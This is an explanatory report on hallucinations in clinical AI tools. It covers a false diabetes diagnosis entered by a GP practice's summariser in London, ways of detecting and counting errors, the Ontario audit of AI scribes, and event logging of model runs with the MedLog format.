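# Hallucinations in clinical AI: incident review from recorded reasoning traces, and the raising of review thresholds

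## What is a hallucination in clinical AI, and what happens after one is found?

Clinical AI is software that takes in information about a patient and produces something a health worker may act on, such as a summary of a hospital letter, a draft consultation note, a suggested diagnosis or an alert. Much of the newer software runs on large language models, which generate text. In this setting, a hallucination is a statement that the software presents as fact but that is false or has no support in the patient's record or medical evidence. Hospitals and developers try to prevent hallucinations, but when one is found, they also have to work out how it arose and decide which later outputs a person should check before anyone relies on them.

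### A false record in London

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received a letter inviting him to the yearly eye screening for people with diabetes, although he did not have the disease. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported how the diagnosis got into his notes. His general practice used Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health that reads incoming documents and suggests a summary and codes for the patient's file. Around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, a summary labelled as the work of "Annie AI" appeared in his record. It did not mention tonsillitis. It listed chest pain and shortness of breath, attributed them to likely angina from coronary artery disease, and added a diagnosis of Type 2 diabetes from late the previous year, with drugs and doses. The sender's address was given as "Health Hospital",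 456 Care Road, "Health City". The patient told Nolan that none of the medical details were accurate, and several of his other medical records supported this.

Dr Matthew Noble, who spoke for the NHS, told Nolan that a medical summariser (a member of staff who condenses incoming documents for the record) had checked the draft, spotted the mistake and started on a corrected version, but was distracted and saved the original by accident. The false summary went into the patient's file and presumably led to the screening invitation. The patient thought the letter was an administrative error. He had a routine blood test the next day, and the nurse there questioned the diagnosis. When he said he was not diabetic, they went through his history and found the AI-generated notes. He later requested his full records and found the entry that had introduced the diabetes diagnosis.

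Noble called it a "one-off case of human error" and stressed that Annie only makes suggestions, which a human must review before anyone files them. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable if the system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The two accounts are compatible. Human error explains how the false text got past the check, but not why Annie wrote it. The address looks like filler from a template or a sample letter, so something other than the tonsillitis letter might have got into the tool's input, but this is a guess because Anima did not answer Nolan's questions. The cause matters well beyond one practice, since Anima advertises that more than 1,000 providers trust its products. Mixed-up inputs would also need a different fix from a model that invents a letter when it cannot read the real one.

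In patient safety, this was an incident, an error that reached a patient's care. If the summariser had saved the corrected version, the same false text would have been a near miss, an error caught in time. Annie's output would have been the same either way, so the number of incidents depends as much on how well the checks worked that month as on how often the software was wrong.

### Hallucination, omission and diagnostic error

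Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, reviewed 21 sources and found no consensus on what counts as a hallucination, or on whether the word is a good one (one source prefers "AI misinformation"). They add that the differing definitions make it hard to compare studies or to estimate how common the problem is.

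The narrower definitions compare the output with a source text. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written discharge instructions, counts clinical information as a hallucination if it is neither in the reference text nor entailed by it. The reviewers in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries* used an even narrower definition. They classed an invented follow-up with rheumatology as a hallucination, but when a summary described a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker, they classed the error as an "inaccuracy".

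Comparing an output with its source works well for summaries, which should add nothing new, but badly for advice on diagnosis or treatment, which is meant to. For example, a model might recommend tetracycline for a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and has suspected Lyme disease. The output may state every fact about her correctly, but the recommendation is wrong because amoxicillin is the safe and effective choice in pregnancy. A wider definition of hallucination therefore covers any output that is factually incorrect, logically inconsistent or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence, provided the fault could alter a clinical decision. This includes errors in medical knowledge and reasoning that a check against the patient's notes can miss.

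*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) uses an even stricter grading rule, under which a response fails if even one claim is unsupported by the input or medically false. Invented lab values, impossible dose ranges and unsupported claims that one event caused another all make a response fail. So does a correct guideline if the input gives no evidence for it.

The definition at the start of this discussion falls between these. It does not count the correct guideline as a hallucination, because medical evidence supports it. It does count the false smoking history, even if no decision depends on it. This is the safer choice for incident review, because nobody can tell at the time which line of a record a later doctor will rely on.

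An omission is a clinically relevant fact that was available to the AI but is missing from its output. Some classifications count omissions as hallucinations. The taxonomy in *Large language models in healthcare* does so for omissions with clinical consequences, on the grounds that leaving out a contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment) may do as much harm as inventing a fact. Omissions are harder to detect than false statements, though, because a reader has to go back to the source to notice them. A patient quoted in Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026) complained that information entered into Anima's triage system had several times failed to reach the GP, so that things were missed. This is one uncorroborated account, and it does not establish whether the AI summary or something else in the practice lost the information.

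Diagnostic error is an older term that concerns the patient's diagnosis. The US National Academies' definition, quoted in *Ten years on*, covers failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem and failure to communicate that explanation to the patient. According to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, no single definition has satisfied the field, though an early and influential one covered missed, delayed and wrong diagnoses, as judged in hindsight. This report uses the term to mean a missed, wrong or delayed diagnosis, whatever its cause. A hallucination is one possible cause, but either can occur without the other.

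The false smoking history is an example of the first kind of hallucination, a false statement alongside a correct diagnosis. If the man had come in with a sprained ankle, the doctor could have diagnosed and treated it correctly while the false history remained in the man's file. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which examined 100 visits, found that models could write accurate summaries but were prone to hallucinating and leaving out information, and that individual errors had, on average, a low potential for harm.

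A diagnosis can also be wrong when every statement in the record is true. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, a hospital study that did not concern AI, found diagnostic errors in 15% of adult medical inpatients. Doctors had commonly failed to consider the correct diagnosis, order the appropriate tests or act on examination findings. For example, a patient's notes may accurately describe her breathlessness, but nobody considers that she might have a clot in the lung, which she does. An accurate AI summary of those notes would contain no hallucination, and her doctors would still miss the diagnosis.

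In the remaining case, the false statement causes the harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England found such mistakes in notes drafted by AI scribes, tools that listen to clinicians. If a doctor says "no evidence of multiple sclerosis" and the scribe drops the "no", a colleague who relies on the note could tell the patient that she has the disease. Leaving out one word would have produced a false statement, so omissions and hallucinations can be harder to distinguish in practice than in theory. Annie's summary belongs with this case, except that a nurse asked a question before anyone, as far as Nolan's report shows, treated the man for a disease he did not have.

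### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* explains that the model predicts the most probable continuation of the tokens in its prompt. In a clinical tool, software first assembles that prompt, for example from a set of instructions and the text of a hospital letter. The model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and the software picks one, usually from among the most likely, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete. No step in this cycle checks the text against the patient's record. If the letter is illegible or missing, the model can still produce something that looks like a hospital summary, because that is a likely continuation of a request for one. For this reason, as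 Heydari and Alavi point out, a fluent and coherent answer is not necessarily accurate.

A reasoning model writes working text before its answer, then generates the answer from the prompt and the working together. The reasoning trace is the record of this working text, either in full or as a summary. Because the model generates the working token by token, just as it does the answer, the trace can also contain hallucinations. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of treatment advice for strokes caused by a blocked artery, shows step-by-step traces for one success and one failure. In the failure, the system identified the relevant details of the case, but hallucinated content then led it to the wrong recommendation. A trace like this lets a reviewer see where the false claim enters the text, but the error may have arisen elsewhere, because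 a trace does not necessarily reflect what produced the answer.

### Four steps after a hallucination

The work that follows a hallucination falls into four steps: detect, record, review and adjust the threshold.

A hallucination is detected when a person or a program identifies an output as wrong. In London the summariser detected the error first, but the false version went into the file anyway, and the error had already led to a letter by the time a nurse questioned the diagnosis. The next step is to secure a record of the system's input, output and version, along with the account that staff write once they know of the error. The label on Annie's summary was a small part of such a record, and it let the patient trace the diabetes diagnosis to the software. Reviewers then use this material, including the reasoning trace if there is one, to work out why the output was wrong and why nobody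 stopped it. The last step is to decide how to handle later outputs, in particular how many of them a person must check before use.

One way to make that decision is to set a review threshold. The software gives each output a confidence score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely the output is to be correct. If the score is below the review threshold, a person must check the output before anyone uses it. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a study of AI summaries of reports on clot removal in stroke patients, suggests a similar approach of scoring each generated statement and flagging or suppressing any that fall below a preset level.

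Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 summaries a week, of which 100 score below 0.80 and another 150 score between 0.80 and 0.90. Raising the review threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 increases the number staff check from 100 to 250. Throughout this report, raising the threshold always means more human checking. The extra checking helps only if wrong summaries tend to get low scores and reviewers correct them.

The direction is reversed for a risk score, where a high number means danger. Suppose an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, calls a nurse whenever a patient's estimated risk exceeds 0.20. To have nurses look at more patients, the hospital must lower the threshold, say to 0.10. Raising it would produce fewer alerts, so "raising the threshold" is ambiguous unless the reader knows which kind of score is meant.

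Raising the review threshold would not have helped at the practice that used Annie. By Noble's account, every document already required human review, so the threshold could go no higher, and the failure came after the summariser had spotted the error. Another remedy is to stop using the model for the task. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system for hospitals in Taiwan in which, during development and testing, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the source record. The developers tightened the prompts to forbid new values and required nurses to review, correct and confirm every handover note. They still judged the remaining risk unacceptable for vital signs, so they stopped using the model for these and had the system display the measurements directly. They continued to use the model to summarise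 narrative findings from radiology and examination reports, where it appeared more reliable.

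## How are these errors detected, and how common are they?

Measured error rates depend on how people look for errors, because a hallucination that nobody finds isn't counted. Staff noticed the false diabetes diagnosis in London during their ordinary work. Hospitals can also look for unnoticed errors by checking a random sample of outputs, searching patient records for signs that something went wrong, using software to test what the model wrote, or relying on an outside auditor. These methods find different errors, which is one reason published rates range from under 2% to over 80%.

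### Errors that people notice

The simplest way to find an error is for a reader to notice it in the output. A doctor may see a drug she did not prescribe, and a patient knows whether he has ever smoked, even if no document records it. This needs no extra software, but someone has to report and investigate each error.

Detection works badly when a false statement looks like a true one. In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026), an open-source model wrote questions and answers from passages of medical textbooks. Medically trained annotators gave 98.8% of the items the top mark for relevance to general practice, but found hallucinations in 19.7%. The paper treats the relevance mark as a measure of plausibility, which is a slight stretch because an answer can be on topic without being convincing. Even so, almost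 none of the false answers could have been caught for being off topic.

Omissions are even harder to notice, and many errors that people do notice go uncounted. A busy doctor may correct a wrong dose in a draft without telling anyone, so the hospital never learns of the error, and it is missing from national databases of incident reports too. Of 70 health professionals and researchers who answered a survey in late 2024, 91.8% had come across a medical hallucination. This figure doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many outputs the respondents had read or how many false ones they had accepted.

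### Random review and record triggers

In a random chart review, a hospital draws a sample of AI outputs, whether or not anyone has complained about them, and clinicians compare each one with its source. This is the most direct way to estimate an error rate, because the hospital knows how many outputs the clinicians checked and how many were wrong.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, applied the same kind of check to consultation notes that a language model had written as a test. They recruited 50 doctors. Two of them compared every sentence of each note with the consultation transcript and marked any sentence the transcript did not support. To find omissions, they also marked any clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that was missing from the note. When the two reviewers disagreed, a senior clinician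 with over 20 years of experience decided.

Human checking is slow. Annotators in the textbook study averaged 2.05 minutes per judgement, so 1,000 judgements would take about 34 hours. Hospital letters are longer than textbook answers and would probably take longer to check. Assuming a wage of $20 an hour, Colelough and colleagues estimated that human checking cost $0.68 per item in their first experiment and $2.65 in their second. Generating an item with the same model cost about $0.30 in computing. A hospital that used doctors as reviewers would pay much more for checking.

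A random sample can also miss rare errors. If one summary in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a review of 100 summaries has only about a 10% chance of including one (1 − 0.999^100). For a 95% chance, the hospital would have to review about 3,000, which would take just over 100 hours at the textbook study's pace.

Reviewers also disagree about the errors in an output. When seven annotators with medical training independently labelled model outputs about 20 published case reports, their agreement on the type of hallucination was 0.27 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. One annotator objected that a timeline of a patient's illness left out a gastric bypass, while another objected that the same timeline placed findings at the wrong visits. A hospital that assigns one reviewer to each chart will probably miss some errors that a second reviewer would flag.

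Record triggers are rules that save reviewers time by picking out records in which an error is more likely, such as those of patients who return to hospital unexpectedly within ten days of discharge. Suppose a tool writes 1,000 discharge summaries and 40 of the patients come back. Reviewers read 40 records instead of 1,000 and find an AI error in six. This 15% rate can't be applied to all the summaries, because the trigger selected patients who were doing badly. Some of the six errors may also have had nothing to do with the patients' return.

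Triggers miss errors that have not yet led to the consequence the trigger searches for. A search for unplanned returns would probably have missed the false diabetes diagnosis in London. A narrower rule that flags a new diabetes code in a record with no raised blood sugar result might have found it. But somebody has to think of that rule first, so triggers are better at finding familiar kinds of error than new ones.

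### Automated checks

Software can check every output, which human reviewers rarely have time to do. One method splits the output into separate claims, finds the parts of the patient's record relevant to each, and uses a second language model to judge whether the record supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it. For a discharge summary that says "allergic to penicillin, started on amoxicillin", the software would look up the allergy and the prescription separately.

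Older measures are cheaper but cruder. ROUGE, for example, scores a text by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference text written by a person. Asgari and colleagues point out that such measures capture surface similarity but not meaning. "Evidence of multiple sclerosis" shares nearly every word with "no evidence of multiple sclerosis", so a summary that dropped the "no" would still score well.

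Comparing claims with the record avoids that problem but has others. If the record is wrong, the software will approve a summary that repeats the mistake. If a statement is correct but no passage in the record supports it directly, a person has to decide. The second model can also misjudge a claim. Because the software starts from what the summary contains, finding omissions requires it to check whether each important fact in the record appears in the summary. Colelough and colleagues conclude that automated verification is not yet as reliable as expert review.

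Another method needs no patient record at all. The software puts the same question to the model several times and looks at whether the answers agree. Wording varies even when the content does not, so the software first groups the answers by meaning, with "5 mg daily" and "5 mg once a day" in the same group. It then calculates the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

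H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers in each group, and the sum runs over all groups. If ten answers about a drug dose all mean 5 mg, H is 0. If five mean 5 mg, three mean 10 mg and two mean 50 mg, H is about 1.49, and the software can flag the dose as doubtful.

Semantic entropy measures how consistent a model's answers are, so it can miss an error that the model repeats. If another patient's letter gets into the prompt, all ten answers may report the same false diagnosis, and H will be 0. Generating ten answers also takes roughly ten times as much computing as generating one. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that the results of repeated sampling may change with the format or wording of the prompt.

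### Detectors that use the reasoning trace

A reasoning trace gives a detector more text to work with, but Zhang and colleagues found that including it had mixed effects on detection and sometimes made it worse. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. Their detectors predicted whether an answer was true from the model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text, rather than from the words of the answer. The researchers compared detection with and without the trace for the same answers, at each layer of the model.

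The paper's explanation is that a model can reach the same answer through many different traces, so a detector given the whole trace may learn features of its style that have little to do with whether the answer is right. One unsupported step can also lead to a confident wrong answer even when the trace as a whole is persuasive.

To make the trace useful, the researchers then let the model finish its reasoning, made a small random change to its internal state just before it began the answer, and had it continue. If the answer stayed the same after many such changes, they treated it as stable. They used these results to train a small add-on that represents stable and unstable answers differently, and a detector uses that representation. No one has to label answers as true or false to train the add-on, and the detector does not need to generate extra answers when it is used. On TruthfulQA,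 this improved detection by 19.79% over using the unmodified internal states, to a score of 86.64%.

A mathematical result in the paper bounds the detector's error by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the add-on gets better at separating stable from unstable answers. The second is the error that would remain even if the detector had an exact measure of each answer's stability, and better training cannot reduce it. If a model gives the same wrong answer despite the small changes, a detector based on stability will tend to miss it.

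None of this evidence comes from medicine, and the method needs access to the model's internal states, which a hospital that buys a finished product usually does not have. The evidence still counts against the assumption that a detector will catch more hallucinations simply because it can use the reasoning trace.

### An outside audit in Ontario

An outside auditor can examine evidence that hospitals and vendors might not publish. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the Canadian province approved 20 vendors of AI scribes. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, had sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders ran the recordings through their systems and returned the notes. Medical professionals then assessed whether each note was accurate and complete, and the auditors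 later reviewed their comments.

The systems of all 20 approved vendors produced notes with at least one kind of inaccuracy. Nine systems fabricated information, including referrals for therapy and blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Some notes stated "no masses found" or that the patient had anxiety, although the recordings mentioned neither. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

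These figures count vendors, not notes. Each of the 20 vendors submitted notes for two recordings, for a total of 40 notes. If nine vendors had a hallucination in one or both of their notes, then between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes (22.5% to 45%) contained one. Forty notes from two consultations are too few to estimate how a scribe performs across a province.

The vendors may even have looked better than they were, because they generated the notes on their own premises with no live demonstration. They had to declare that they had not edited the notes, but the auditors pointed out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times or altered the result.

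Supply Ontario had seen these inaccuracies and approved the vendors anyway. The accuracy of the notes made up 4% of the maximum score, compared with 30% for a vendor's presence in Ontario. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still qualified. The 20 approved vendors averaged 12 points out of 20.

The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had arisen in testing, not in use with doctors, according to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*. Officials said that there had been no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 doctors in the province who use scribes, and that doctors must review the notes, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. Crawford is right that a test on two recordings cannot show how often errors reach patients. But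 an absence of reports is weak evidence of safety, because someone must notice an error and link it to the scribe before they can report it. The Auditor General of Ontario found that the scribes did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked a note.

Outside audits are infrequent. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, notes that the auditor's office follows up on its recommendations after two years and again after five. A vendor could replace the model behind its scribe several times in that period, so hospitals cannot rely on such an audit to catch current errors.

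### What the published rates measure

The best-documented rates for consultation notes come from Asgari and colleagues. They generated 450 notes in 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each using 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Of the 12,999 sentences in these notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The reviewers classed 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations, and negation errors, such as the dropped "no", made up 30%.

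Omissions were more common than hallucinations. The notes left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%), and the reviewers classed 286 of these omissions as major, more than three times the number of major hallucinations. A hospital that looked only for false statements would therefore have missed most of the serious errors. The share of relevant facts left out must be higher than 3.45%, because consultations also contain greetings and small talk that no note should include.

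This works out to about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones per note. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that human-written notes average at least one error and four omissions. The AI figures are slightly lower, but different reviewers produced the two sets, and hallucinations are only one kind of error a note can contain.

The textbook study's rate is much higher. Colelough and colleagues had LLaMA-70B-Instruct write a question and an answer from a passage. Of the 5,543 results, 1,090 (19.7%) met their broad definition of a hallucination, which includes answers that are irrelevant or don't follow the instructions. In a second experiment, models answered questions from the finished set, and the rate for a model of the same size was 9.3%. Phrasing also affected the rate. For example, questions that asked which drug is not safe produced more hallucinations than questions that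 asked which drug is safe.

Models can also accept false information from the prompt. Colelough and colleagues cite an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who inserted a single made-up detail into patient descriptions and gave these to six models. The models repeated or built on the detail in up to 82% of their outputs. Because the researchers deliberately corrupted the inputs, this figure shows how easily a model can be misled, not how often it errs on an accurate record. The risk still matters in practice because real records contain mistakes. If a patient's file already contains a false diabetes diagnosis, a summariser may well carry it into the next letter.

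Some hallucinations arise from poor reasoning about accurate information. Across seven tasks testing medical reasoning and biomedical information retrieval, a median of 76.6% of responses from seven general-purpose models were free of hallucinations, compared with 51.3% for four models specialised in medicine. Physicians examined the remaining hallucinations and attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to gaps in medical knowledge. For example, a model might describe a drug's effects correctly but name the drug as the cause of a rash that appeared before the patient took it.

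On those tasks, prompting a model to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. Asgari and colleagues found the opposite with consultation notes. When the model extracted facts from the transcript before writing the note, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with a structured prompt without this step. This may be because reasoning can help a model find an answer, but when it only has to report a conversation, an extra step gives it another chance to lose or distort something.

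Diagnostic errors need separate figures. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested 21 language models on 29 standard cases. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the models received each case in stages, and medical students scored the answers against the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time* reports that the models failed to produce an accurate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time when they had only the initial symptoms. Every model reached the correct final diagnosis in more than 90% of cases once it had all the relevant information.

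The researchers combined accuracy in five areas of clinical reasoning into one score, which HealthDay (2026) describes as the area of a polygon. Uneven performance lowers this area more than it would lower an average. A model with 0.9 in four areas and 0.2 in the fifth would average 0.76, but its polygon would cover only 56% of the maximum. This suits clinical use because a doctor who asks for help early needs a list of possible diagnoses, and a model's skill at naming the disease once all the tests are back is of little use to her then.

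### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| Source | Task | Judges | Counted out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Writing consultation notes, in 18 set-ups | Two doctors per note, plus a senior clinician | 12,999 note sentences; 49,590 transcript sentences | 1.47% hallucinated; 3.45% omitted |
| Colelough and colleagues | Writing questions and answers from textbook passages | Medically trained annotators | 5,543 questions and answers | 19.7% hallucinated |
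| Auditor General of Ontario | Writing notes from two simulated consultations | Medical professionals | 20 vendors | 9 fabricated information; 12 recorded the wrong drug |
| Mass General Brigham | Listing possible diagnoses from initial symptoms | Medical students, using a reference work | Answers by 21 models on 29 cases | Over 80% failed |

The first figure in the last column, 1.47%, is a share of sentences, and a note contains about 29 of them, so the column does not show that AI is safest at writing notes. If each of the 191 hallucinated sentences in the consultation study had been in a different note, 42% of the 450 notes would have contained a hallucination. The true share must be lower if some notes had several, but it could still be far above 1.47%. The share of notes with an error is closer to what a doctor needs to know, because she signs the whole note. It is also the figure to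 compare with the textbook study, which counted whole answers.

These rates would not be comparable even if they shared a denominator. The annotators in the textbook study counted irrelevant answers as hallucinations, but the doctors in the consultation study did not. The 1.47% is also not the error rate of any one product, because it is an average over 18 set-ups, including one that extracted facts first and that the researchers judged too error-prone to pursue. The 80% failure rate for early diagnosis is for a harder task, in which a list of possible diagnoses can fail because it omits one disease, even if every statement in it is true. That rate does not show that the models are worse than doctors, because the doctors in the study described earlier, who made diagnostic errors in 15% of the medical inpatients, could examine their patients and order tests.

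All these figures come from models available in 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well make fewer errors, but a hospital cannot tell how many fewer from the older rates, and a better model may still perform worse in a tool with a poor prompt.

Comparisons are much more informative when only one thing changes. Asgari and colleagues revised a prompt and its template, and major hallucinations across 25 notes fell from 4 to 1 while major omissions fell from 24 to 10. The fall in hallucinations could partly be luck because there were so few of them. But the task and the method of judging stayed the same, so the revision is the most likely reason for the fall in omissions. A hospital can make the same kind of comparison when it changes its own tool.

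### Estimating the errors that nobody found

A hospital measuring its own error rate still has to allow for the errors its checks miss. It can estimate these with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch is marked. If a quarter are, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

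Here is a constructed example with AI errors. Over a month, clinicians flag 30 errors in a tool's outputs. Auditors then check the same outputs without seeing the clinicians' list and flag 40 errors, of which 10 are on both lists. The clinicians had therefore found 10 of the auditors' 40 errors, or a quarter. If they found a quarter of all errors, their 30 imply a total of 120:

30 × 40 / 10 = 120

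The two lists together contain 60 different errors (30 + 40 − 10), so an estimated 60 more, half of the total, went undetected. The estimate is rough because it depends on an overlap of only 10. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of about 115 errors, with a 95% interval from roughly 70 to 160.

The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, so the auditors are as likely to find an error the clinicians flagged as one the clinicians missed. In practice, some errors are easier to spot than others. Both groups will tend to notice a male patient's "hysterectomy", and both may overlook a slightly wrong date. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. In the extreme case, suppose the outputs contain another 80 errors that neither group can detect because the patient records contain the same mistakes. Neither list would change, so the estimate would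 still be 120, but the true total would be 200.

The estimate can also be too high. If clinicians correct some of the errors they flag and the auditors see only the corrected versions, the auditors cannot find those errors, so the overlap shrinks. If it fell from 10 to 5 while the lists stayed the same length, the estimate would double to 240. False alarms can also inflate the estimate. If 10 of the auditors' 40 flags turned out to be correct statements, and none of these were on the clinicians' list, removing them would lower the estimate from 120 to 90.

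A hospital can avoid some of these problems by keeping the clinicians' list from the auditors, confirming each error before counting it, and estimating obvious and subtle errors separately if there are enough of each. It also has to give the auditors the model's original text, which is possible only if the system saved it before anyone edited it.

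## What is recorded about an AI output, and who must be told when it goes wrong?

The label on Annie's false summary in London identified the tool, but not the input it was given or the model that generated the text. Reviewers need up to three records to investigate an error like this. The event log automatically records every use of the AI system, and it includes the reasoning trace if the hospital has one. People write the incident report after someone notices an error. In London, a log could have shown which document went into the prompt, but only a person could have reported that the summariser spotted the mistake and then saved the wrong version.

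### What an event log contains

Most hospitals keep an audit log of who opened which patient's file and when. These logs do not show which AI model ran or what it was given. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose a standard format for recording this information, called MedLog, in *A global log for medical AI*. They modelled it on syslog, a protocol that lets many different computers report events to a central server. MedLog creates a record each time a model runs, whether a doctor, a patient or another program started it.

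Each record has nine fields. The last column of this table gives an invented example, in which a diagnostic assistant advises an emergency doctor about a woman who is short of breath.

| Field | What it holds | Constructed entry |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time, server, and identifiers for the event and its run | 14 March, 10:42; run 417, event 3; parent: event 2 |
| Model instance | Model and version, databases searched, any late changes to the model | Diagnostic assistant, version 2.3 |
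| User identity | The program that called the model and, where possible, the person behind it | Patient record system, for Dr A |
| Target identity | The patient, or other subject, that the output is about | Patient 8841 |
| Inputs | Prompt, instructions and data, or pointers to them | Triage note; summary of an old letter: "Clot in the lung, 2019" |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Reasoning trace, retrieved passages, measures of uncertainty | Trace: "An earlier clot makes a new one more likely" |
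| Outputs | What the clinician or patient saw, and any score that decides whether a person reviews it | "Probably a clot in the lung. She had one in 2019." Confidence 0.93, review threshold 0.90 |
| Outcomes | What clinicians did next and what happened to the patient | Scan at 11:30: no clot |
| User feedback | Ratings or comments | Dr A, 11:50: "It was her mother who had the clot" |

The software builds this record in stages. When the model starts, the first message fills in the fields from the header to the inputs, so a record exists even if the model then fails. Later messages add the output and, perhaps months afterwards, the outcome.

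The outcome is the hardest field to fill in. Dr A might have ordered the scan even without the assistant's advice, and the log shows only that the scan came after the advice. Noori and colleagues therefore recommend noting how strong the evidence is for each link between an output and an outcome.

To save space and protect privacy, the input field of a record can hold a pointer to a document instead of a copy. If someone later corrects the document, the pointer may lead reviewers to the corrected version instead of the one the model read. A hospital that logs pointers therefore has to keep old versions of its documents.

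In places with little infrastructure, MedLog allows a minimal record of the header, model and output. This would be enough to count how often a tool is used and to find every output from a faulty version. It could not have shown whether Annie received the wrong letter, because it omits the inputs.

### How linked events rebuild a run

Many tools call a model several times before they show an answer. The record above is the third event in run 417. Suppose that in the first event, a model picked out an old clinic letter as relevant. The letter said that the patient's mother had a clot in the lung in 2019. In the second event, the model condensed the letter and dropped the words "the patient's mother". In the third, it reasoned sensibly from the shortened text.

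A reviewer who saw only the third record would find a false statement that matched its input. The header lists event 2 as the parent, so she can open that record, compare the letter with the summary and see where the mistake entered. The summarising step would then need fixing, since a better diagnostic prompt would still have received the same false history.

Linked records can also reveal uncertainty that is not visible in the final answer. At a hospital in San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged a language model that helped to fill in a quality report on sepsis care. The software put each question to the model seven times for each section of notes and took the majority answer. When the question was whether a patient had already been discharged, the seven answers differed at least once for 36.6% of the patients the model was asked about, which a log of only the majority answers would not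 have shown.

The researchers measured agreement by comparing all 21 pairs of the seven answers. If six answers match and one differs, 15 of the 21 pairs agree, which gives a score of 71%. The average score across all patients and questions was 95.4%. High agreement does not make an answer correct, because the model can repeat the same error, which semantic entropy can also miss.

The San Diego software followed fixed steps. An AI agent, which chooses its own steps and tools, is harder to log because it is less clear where one event ends and the next begins. MedLog's identifiers should handle this in principle, but Noori and colleagues leave demonstrating it to future work.

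### What the four pilots logged

| Place | What the AI did | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of organ failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Warned of worsening tetanus | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answered questions for sepsis reports | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

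The pilots logged over 3.1 million records, which shows that hospitals can log AI at scale, but about 93% came from the appointment model in New York. Only the San Diego system used a language model, and it produced about one in 835 of the records. It used the model for 48 of the 60 patients, with a median of 63 records each, so a single patient's report can involve dozens of model calls. None of the pilots logged a scribe, a summariser or a conversational diagnostic assistant for doctors.

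The choice of what to log also limits what reviewers can learn. In Ho Chi Minh City, the software created a record only when the model put the probability of severe tetanus above 50%. Clinicians could use the records to study false alarms, and they annotated 1,105 of them. But if the model gave a deteriorating patient a probability of 30%, the software created no record, so reviewers cannot tell from the log how often the model missed someone.

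Staff can bypass the log. If a doctor pastes a patient's symptoms into a chatbot on her own phone, the hospital has no record of it, and a count based on the log will understate how much AI its staff use.

### The execution record and the reasoning trace

An event log mixes two kinds of evidence, the execution record and the reasoning trace. The surrounding software writes the execution record, which covers the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the tool calls, the output and the times. This record can be incomplete, and a clock can be wrong, but the software copies these items as they occur. The model writes the reasoning trace, which can be as wrong as the answer. If the trace includes "I checked the allergy list" but the execution record contains no such lookup, reviewers should believe the execution record.

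MedLog uses the same field, for internal artifacts, to hold both the model's reasoning trace and the passages that the software retrieved for it. The field is optional, and a hospital can fill it for every use, for a random sample, only for cases flagged as risky, or more often after a major update. If a hospital leaves the field empty to avoid storing traces, it may lose the retrieved passages too, unless it logs the complete prompt as an input. Retrieved passages are often the quickest way to find out why an answer was wrong, so hospitals should save them whatever they decide about traces.

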